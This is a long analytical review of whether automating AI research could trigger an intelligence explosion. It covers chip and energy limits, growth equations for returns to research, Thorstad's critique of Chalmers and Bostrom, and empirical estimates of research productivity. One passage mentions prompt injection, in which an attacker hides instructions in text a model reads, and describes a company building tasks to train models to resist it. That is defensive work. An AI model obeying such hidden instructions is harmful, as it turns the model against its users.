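The stronger objection is that hardware takes a long time to improve and build. Much of the past progress came from shrinking transistors, which let engineers keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry forecast that the spacing between transistor gates would fall from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, about 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Doubling every two years over the same period would have given about 180 times as many. Stacking transistors in layers could add more, but it makes heat harder to remove.

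In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives heat as one of his main reasons for expecting progress to slow, since a chip can carry only so much power before it overheats. He also says that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which probably takes the names of manufacturing processes too literally. The industry calls the process with the 48-nanometre spacing a "3-nanometre" process. Transistors have more room to shrink than Thorstad's comparison suggests, but the forecast supports his broader point that shrinking them has become difficult.

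Wires are another problem. The charge needed per centimetre of wire at a given voltage barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so smaller transistors don't reduce the energy needed to use long wires. Moving data between a processor and its memory takes especially large amounts of energy. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much. Faster arithmetic is also of little use if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, so an AI company that wants more computing power needs more and better memory as well as more processors.

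The supply of electricity could also limit growth in computing power. If a company with a million H100s wanted a thousand times as much computing power from the same chips, it would need 700 gigawatts, more than half of the generating capacity that the United States had in 2022. With chips at the estimated CMOS ceiling, it would need only about 3.4 gigawatts, but somebody would first have to invent those chips and build the factories to make them.

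Cheaper chips wouldn't remove this constraint. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at US industrial prices. Even if the chips were free, the total cost would fall only about elevenfold. Any further reduction would require cheaper electricity or less electricity per operation.

Thorstad lists several steps in producing more hardware, including mining materials, building factories and their equipment, and generating and distributing power. He doubts that all of them could become thousands of times faster overnight, and even one slow step can hold back the rest. For example, if a new generation of chips took 18 months to design and two months to manufacture, using AI to make design instantaneous would speed up the process only tenfold. Some steps take far longer than two months. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme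 ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

AI might shorten some of these times by running better simulations or controlling robots that build factories, but concrete would still need time to set and machines would still have to be delivered. These constraints make a hardware-driven explosion within days or weeks very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against one that takes decades, since people have expanded chip production and power generation many times. Thorstad says his reasons for doubt don't show that the singularity is physically impossible.

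### Better software on the same chips

The usual reply is that better software doesn't need new chips. A new training method that gets the same result with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and a company can start using it the same day. A software-only explosion would be an intelligence explosion driven by such improvements on a roughly fixed stock of hardware, so nobody would have to build factories or power stations first.

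A commenter on the forum post replied to Cannel that an AI rewriting its own code isn't trying to change the thermodynamic efficiency of its chips. Cannel responded that the brain's software is also reasonably efficient, which would leave less room for improvement, but he conceded that this argument was "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

Nobody knows how much algorithms can still improve. Thorstad notes that researchers have worked on neural networks and search algorithms for a very long time, and may already be close to the best possible versions. Carlsmith's central estimate, that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, suggests there is more room. If it is right, a single H100 is already fast enough and lacks only the right software and perhaps more memory. But the estimate is very uncertain, and it doesn't show that anyone could find that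 software quickly.

AI researchers have to test their ideas to find better software, and most tests need chips. If a laboratory that can run 100 tests a week replaced its staff with AI systems that produce 10,000 ideas a week, it would still have to choose which 100 to test. The AI systems might be much better at choosing, which would speed up progress considerably. But if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, the other 9,900 ideas will have to wait.

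Software improvements would also let each test use less computation. If the laboratory halved the computation per test, it could run 200 tests a week. This would help the next round of research, provided that small tests remained informative. Some ideas work well in small models but fail in large ones, and if researchers had to test every promising idea at full size, the reduction in computation might disappear as the models grew.

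Tests take time as well as chips. Ord estimates that one round of improvement takes seconds for a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, but months for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. An AI could revise its scaffold thousands of times a day, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. A shortage of hardware could therefore still slow a software-only explosion. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many large training runs researchers needed to find each real improvement.

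## Growth models of self-improvement

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems expand the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. For example, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chip design has a similar loop, because faster chips run better design tools, but it has never led to runaway progress. A loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and economists have a simple model for comparing the two.

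### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. In the version for AI, S is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. Apart from a constant that sets the overall speed, S grows at a proportional rate of

E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, duplication limits them to 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. If β is 0, the same researchers can keep doubling efficiency at the same pace forever. If β is 0.5, their rate of progress halves each time efficiency quadruples.

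As long as people do the research, E grows only when the company hires more of them. But if AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S in the equation gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

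Researchers usually state this test as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.5, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the first, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long, or 4.2 months. Each later doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. If β is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last and has twice as many researchers, so every doubling takes six months. If β is 1.5, each doubling needs 2.8 times as much research as the last but has only twice as many researchers,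 so the doublings keep getting longer.

| β | r | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | 37 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the one that runs to infinity. A critic therefore has to show that the returns to AI research diminish faster than the AI workforce grows, not just that they diminish.

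The threshold also matters less than it may seem. A thousandfold gain takes 3.7 years if β is 0.9, where the model runs to infinity, and seven years if β is 1.1, where growth gradually slows. A critic who proved that r was slightly below 1 would have ruled out endless acceleration, but not a very large improvement within a decade.

### Why infinity is not a forecast

When β is 0.5, the model passes a thousandfold gain less than three weeks before it reaches infinity. The tenth doubling takes about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Long before that, something the equation leaves out, such as the time needed to train a new model, would slow the process. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats the infinity as a sign that some other behaviour must take over before the predicted date.

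Population growth is a cautionary example. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The curve described past growth well, and as Thorstad points out, the population did grow very quickly for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But the curve had no term for falling birth rates. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

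Ord's own equations add the time that each round of improvement takes. The standard model assumes that every tiny gain speeds up research immediately, but a new AI system can't do research until it has been built. If improvements instead arrive every six months, with β still at 0.5 and the first step still doubling efficiency, then efficiency after each step is 2, 4.8, 15, 76, 740 and about 21,000 times its starting level. It passes a thousandfold gain in the third year rather than after 20 months. It never becomes infinite, but it still grows faster than any exponential.

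Ord therefore expects that an explosion, if one happened, would be faster than exponential but finite at every date. This kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of equations in the continuous model, but if each round takes some minimum time, it occurs whenever the gain per round rises more than proportionally with ability.

He describes a likely course in which progress starts at the exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter, so if each one brings the same percentage gain, progress settles into a faster exponential before levelling off at some ceiling. The change would be dramatic even if growth never became infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

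The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme version in 1985. If AIs took over the work of improving computers, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which they worked. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. This is the case in which β is 0. Ord objects that making chips faster has required more and more labour and capital.

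He also warns against reading too much into a measured value of r. Returns could rise or fall next year, and near the threshold a small measurement error changes the long-run prediction completely. A measurement above 1 is therefore only some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is only some evidence against it.

### Bottlenecks

The simple model also assumes that AI labour is the only input to research, but experiments need computing power too. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

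Suppose research uses computing power C and AI labour L with equal weights, and σ is 0.5. Research output is then

1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

If C and L are both 1, output is 1. Output rises to 1.33 if L is 2, and to 1.82 if L is 10. With unlimited AI labour, the second term vanishes and output is 2. A company with a billion AI researchers would therefore do research only twice as fast as before, until it got more computing power or learned to run its experiments with less. If research effort can't rise above that level and β is greater than 0, progress eventually slows.

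This is a strong objection if σ is 0.5, but the result is very sensitive to that number. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 16 if σ is 0.8 and 512 if σ is 0.9, and there is no limit if σ is 1. The limit also depends on the weights. If σ is 0.5 but computing power has a weight of only 0.1, the limit is ten rather than two. Economists have little evidence about σ or the weights for AI research, so even if there is a bottleneck, it is hard to estimate how much progress could happen before it takes effect.

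Another possible bottleneck is the quality of the researchers. The simple model treats better software as simply adding more AI researchers of the same kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, since a thousand beginners might never have the idea that one excellent researcher has. The paper therefore distinguishes efficiency, how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

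This weakens the argument that cheap copies would be enough for an explosion. But it also gives AI a second way to speed up research, because each newly automated task no longer has to wait for people. In the example above, if the scarce input were human labour and its weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the limit would rise from two to ten and then to 100. Rapid automation could therefore keep raising the limit, though it wouldn't make computing power less scarce.

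### Adding more loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the simple model by drawing AI progress as a network of arrows. An arrow from AI capabilities to algorithmic improvements, for example, means that more capable AI finds improvements faster. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop of arrows to get its strength, then add up the strengths. If the total is above 1, better algorithms lead to faster growth without more people or chips.

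The simple model has two loops. Better algorithms affect the next improvement directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and they also add AI researchers, with a strength of λ. The total is above 1 when λ is larger than β, the same test as before. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so one weak arrow can make the whole loop weak. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 1% more capable, but AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements only 0.2% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.2.

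Cunningham and colleagues also show how acceleration could begin and then fade. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would only double. Acceleration could also fade because an algorithm may have little room left to improve. A program that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can't become more than twice as fast. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making existing models run faster, rather than in designing new kinds of models, where results are harder to check.

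Even a long acceleration might be narrow. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms without improving much at tasks like running a hospital, because the abilities that feed back into AI research need not be the ones most employers want. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not help an AI learn tasks for which nobody has a clear way to score the answers. An explosion in software efficiency would then fall short of the one Good described, since people would still be better than machines at many intellectual activities.

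Other loops run through the economy. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop. For example, if r is 0.7, software alone can't sustain an acceleration. But if the economic loops contribute another 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. Because this acceleration would no longer come from software alone, it would have to wait for people or machines to build factories and power stations.

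In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built a more general model in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and economic growth pays for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change the result as long as AI learned to do new tasks quickly enough.

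This counters the argument that no explosion can happen if r is below 1. But the six-year figure comes from a simulation that begins with software research fully automated, which hasn't happened yet. The figure also depends on how quickly tasks become automatable, which nobody knows.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also draws on Halperin and Houlden's mathematical work. It gives a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These odds are rough judgements, but their order makes sense. Building a second copy of a chip factory takes few new ideas, so diminishing returns to research matter less for chip production. It also takes a lot of money and time, so the loop most likely to accelerate is among the slowest.

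The loops can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.6 at a rival that learns about it. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each improvement leads to 1.2 more. The paper also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the speed of this process, and that the growing difficulty of research can later end it.

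Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

### Thorstad's case

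Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that it could then grow fast enough for long enough. He gives four reasons besides the physical constraints on chips.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict a singularity. Chalmers imagines a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which would require rapid growth over many orders of magnitude. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that we should think it unlikely without very strong evidence, and he doesn't think showing that it is physically possible is enough.

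A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, replied that accelerating growth is one of the more robust patterns in history. For example, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Predicting that the pattern will continue doesn't seem extraordinary. But population growth is Thorstad's main example of an acceleration that stopped. The historical pattern makes another acceleration less surprising, but it isn't evidence that one would last.

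Another commenter asked why the acceleration would need to last, since a few days might be enough for machines to overtake people for good. A defender of Thorstad's argument answered that a short acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. They seem to disagree partly about what counts as a singularity. Machines that did a hundred times as much research as all human scientists would change the world enormously, even if none surpassed us in intelligence by as much as we surpass mice.

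Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 new US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the problems themselves become harder. Even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

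This argument leaves out a part of the growth equation, the growth of the AI workforce. That growth compounds too, and the outcome depends on whether it compounds faster than the decline. The first commenter on one of Thorstad's blog posts made this point against him, noting that improvements can speed up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. Drugs and crops are also imperfect comparisons, because a new drug can't do the research to find the next one. These examples are good evidence that β is above 0 in most fields, but they can't show that it is above λ in AI research.

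Thorstad applies his bottleneck argument to software as well as chip production. If nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, it would run only ten times as fast. He is right that a single bottleneck can slow self-improvement, but that doesn't mean self-improvement would stop, and a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still be a huge change.

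His last reason is that intelligence seems to rise more slowly than the inputs that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in each of five areas: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If intelligence works the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

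Ord replies that the result depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above another is roughly a ten-to-one favourite. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence, so Ord's point undermines the claim that progress has been linear but does not support the claim that it has been exponential.

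The commenter would measure the price of research labour rather than intelligence. If AI reduced the cost of a year of research work quickly enough, the amount of research could explode, regardless of any measured change in intelligence. This is close to what the growth equation measures. The objection about beginners and Alec Radford also applies here, because a huge amount of cheap labour may not include the abilities that research needs most.

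### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in their design abilities led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It doesn't show that the thesis would hold after many rounds of improvement.

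Thorstad also notes that Chalmers moves from design ability to intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. And if we judge design ability by what people design, the difference between Turing and an average person wasn't small. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

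Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says that the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer might quickly find ways to simplify it, or an AI might read the entire Library of Congress or run on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible, but sees no reason to think that the gains would be large or would continue for long. The Library of Congress, for instance, holds knowledge that humanity already has. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough.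 Thorstad says that these two suggestions restate the hypothesis instead of supporting it.

To get runaway growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for each further unit. This makes β 0 in the growth equation, as in Solomonoff's example. Bostrom bases the assumption on an imagined history in which an AI's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he says would be in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Economists have estimated that doubling the capacity of chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that doubling the hardware doesn't double the intelligence.

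That is enough to refute Bostrom's derivation, but Thorstad also claims that recalcitrance has been rising. Whether it has depends on the unit. Each doubling took more research than the one before, but it also added twice as many transistors, so the research needed per extra transistor fell. Recalcitrance rose only if intelligence grows roughly with the number of doublings rather than transistors, which brings back the problem of choosing a scale. Runaway growth also doesn't require β to be 0, since any value below λ is enough. Thorstad shows that Bostrom hadn't given good evidence for an explosion, but to show that growth would fizzle out, he would need evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI research itself.

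## Measured returns to research in computing and AI

Whether a growth model predicts an explosion depends on numbers that nobody can work out from theory alone. Economists have tried to estimate them from the history of computer chips and AI software. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the data are poor and partly because people, not AI systems, did nearly all of the research they studied.

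### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones (the economist behind the growth equation) and colleagues. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so if growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, productivity must be falling. They found falling productivity in every area they examined. According to the blog Nintil, a later study applied the same method outside the United States and got a similar result.

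*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses Moore's law as its main example. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a figure Thorstad uses against Bostrom. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that the productivity of chip research was falling by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years.

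These figures show that β is above 0 for chips, but not that r is below 1. If density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density, so r was about 5.

If AI systems running on a fixed number of chips had done all of this research, the number of AI researchers would have doubled every two years as the chips improved. Sustaining Moore's law required research effort to double only about every ten years, so progress would have sped up even though each doubling was harder than the last. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that this growing difficulty is unsurprising given how much chips had already improved. By its figures, 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense, and the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers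 as the first.

An r of 5 is probably too high for predicting the effects of AI. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily run twice as many AI researchers, and much past progress depended on expensive new equipment as well as researchers. Shrinking transistors has also become much harder.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

A software-only explosion also depends on how easily AI labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity of substitution, σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

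Whitfill and Wu first worked out how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is that λ exceeds β, as in the simple model. If σ is 1, the condition is stricter, because computing power stays fixed and only the labour part of research effort grows. With equal weights on the two inputs, λ has to be more than twice β, so r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

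The method is to look at how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves, the company will use four times as much computing power per employee if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose. Companies would behave this way if they could easily replace people with computing power. The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58.

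But the companies were also training much larger models, and researchers may need large experiments to learn how large models behave. If the price of computing power halves while the largest training runs become ten times as big, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, the price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. Companies would do this if they couldn't use people in place of experiments.

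The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, adding AI researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the employee counts include people who don't do research. The biggest problem is that the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes, so the data can't show how companies adjust that number, which is what the second version is meant to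 measure.

The baseline assumes that only the total amount of computing power matters. If that were true, accounting for the size of training runs should have barely changed the estimate, but it reduced σ from 2.58 to about zero. The scale of experiments therefore probably matters, although the assumed ratio may have exaggerated the drop.

Even if frontier experiments are a bottleneck today, AI might learn to do without most of them. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. A one-off saving like this wouldn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but AI that kept getting better at predicting how large models behave from small ones would keep reducing the computing power research needs. Past data can't show whether this will happen. As the title of *The software intelligence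 explosion debate needs experiments* suggests, researchers may have to test it directly, for example by giving similar teams at a company different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

### How fast AI software improves

To estimate r for AI software, researchers compare how fast the software improves with how fast research input grows. They usually measure improvement by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If research input had doubled every year over the same period, r would be 1.5, and the interval would give a range of about 0.9 to 2.4.

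Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned such averages in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations in small models and added others from published research, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with computing power. This counts against a software-only explosion, because gains that depend on growing computing power would be smaller on a fixed stock of chips.

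Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about returns. It combines evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measures research effort by the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. An earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu cite, also found this possible, but its evidence varied by field.

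Counting only researchers can overstate r, because their computing power has grown too. Suppose software efficiency doubled four times while the number of researchers doubled twice. That gives an r of 2. But if the computing power used for experiments doubled six times over the same period, and it counts as much as labour, with σ at 1, then total research input doubled four times and r is only 1. On a fixed stock of chips, only the labour half of that input could grow, so the value to compare with the threshold is 0.5. The same record can therefore give a value well above or well below the threshold, depending on how much of the efficiency gain is attributed to computing power.

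Researchers also disagree about how much extra labour would achieve. According to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Forethought's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6 (a λ of about 1.4). Whitfill and Wu don't allow λ to exceed 1, because people working at the same time are likely to duplicate some of each other's work. If β were 1.2, Chan and colleagues' assumption would lead to an explosion and Forethought's would not.

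### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In September 2026 Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. This would put the present loop between 0.1 and 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, where a total strength above 1 produces acceleration. Naam calls the calibration tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

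The loop works only if more AI activity produces more useful research, the research produces better software, and the better software allows more or better AI activity. The strengths of these links multiply, so if just one were five times as strong as it seems, a loop with an apparent strength of 0.2 would be at the threshold of 1.

Naam's evidence on whether AI activity produces useful research comes from OpenAI. The company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Each doubling of tokens came with about 7% more experiments, an elasticity of about 0.1. Even if every other link in the loop passed on gains in full, the loop's overall strength would be only about 0.1.

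However, the number of experiments may be a poor measure of useful research. OpenAI can't run more experiments than its chips allow, but AI may help its researchers choose better ones and learn more from the results. If each experiment had also become three times as valuable, useful research would have risen 4.8-fold and the elasticity would be about 0.3, still well below 1. The loop would then be three times as strong.

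Naam also argues that training models and running them longer on each problem bring steeply diminishing returns. He cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace of progress. This suggests that research is getting harder, but the growth equation would predict the same result if AI were supplying some of the extra effort needed to sustain progress. To judge how strong the feedback loop is, we would need to know how much of that effort came from AI and how much from new chips and staff.

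Third, models working without help on research tasks inside OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 15 minutes. People therefore still slow much of the process. This helps to explain why the loop is weak now, but it also makes the present loop a poor guide to one in which AI does all the research. Naam is right that full automation wouldn't eliminate diminishing returns, but a fast-growing AI workforce could still outweigh them.

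The gap might also close quickly. If the loop's strength doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in about 2.3 years and tenfold in about 3.3. Nobody has measured how fast it is growing, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. The wider loops that Davidson and colleagues modelled could close part of the gap, so software would not have to close all of it.

Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that no explosion is under way, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

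### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. The cost of progress also depends on how progress is measured. Suppose a company triples its research spending every year and its models gain ten points a year on some test. Each point then costs three times as much as it did the year before. But if every ten points let AI do four times as much useful research, the amount of useful research is growing faster than spending.

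The effect of better ideas is also hard to separate from that of more chips. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics responded to METR's study by pointing out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes on the other side of the debate, thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics because in both fields AI systems can check answers and practise thousands of times. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026, he says, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. He expects a similar jump in AI research. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

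If Patel is right, companies' past returns on human researchers may be a poor guide to the returns on automated ones. But if computing power is the bottleneck, 50 times as much work would bring far less than 50 times as much progress.

### The supply of training data

Some sceptics expect data, rather than computing power, to become the bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the argument of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, that AI research requires many skills people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, recognising promising ideas and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been recorded, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. A model that learned more efficiently would still lack this data.

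Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains what they are doing. He suspects that recording enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use it would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to train a model on it. Delays like these could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

Companies already face a version of this problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for training AI models. Some teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing these tasks requires experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says the supply of top experts is limited. He warns that rushing such tasks leads to "slop".

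Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that AI companies will find ways around the shortage of training data. AI can make its own data where machines can check the answers. For example, it can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose solutions prove correct, and train the next model on them. Much of AI research involves code, which machines can also test. For areas machines can't check, companies have plenty of money to spend. They already pay billions of dollars a year for outside data, and by some guesses they use about a fifth of their computing power to generate more.

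Davidson also expects AI to find ways to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's driverless cars needed vastly more. This shows that today's methods are far from the best possible, although the comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems can invent a better learning method using the data they already have. Davidson thinks this will probably happen quickly. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new approaches of this kind. If Reed is right, a shortage of data would make an intelligence explosion within a few months unlikely, but he estimates that it would delay one by several years rather than prevent it permanently.

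## Tests and records of AI systems doing AI research

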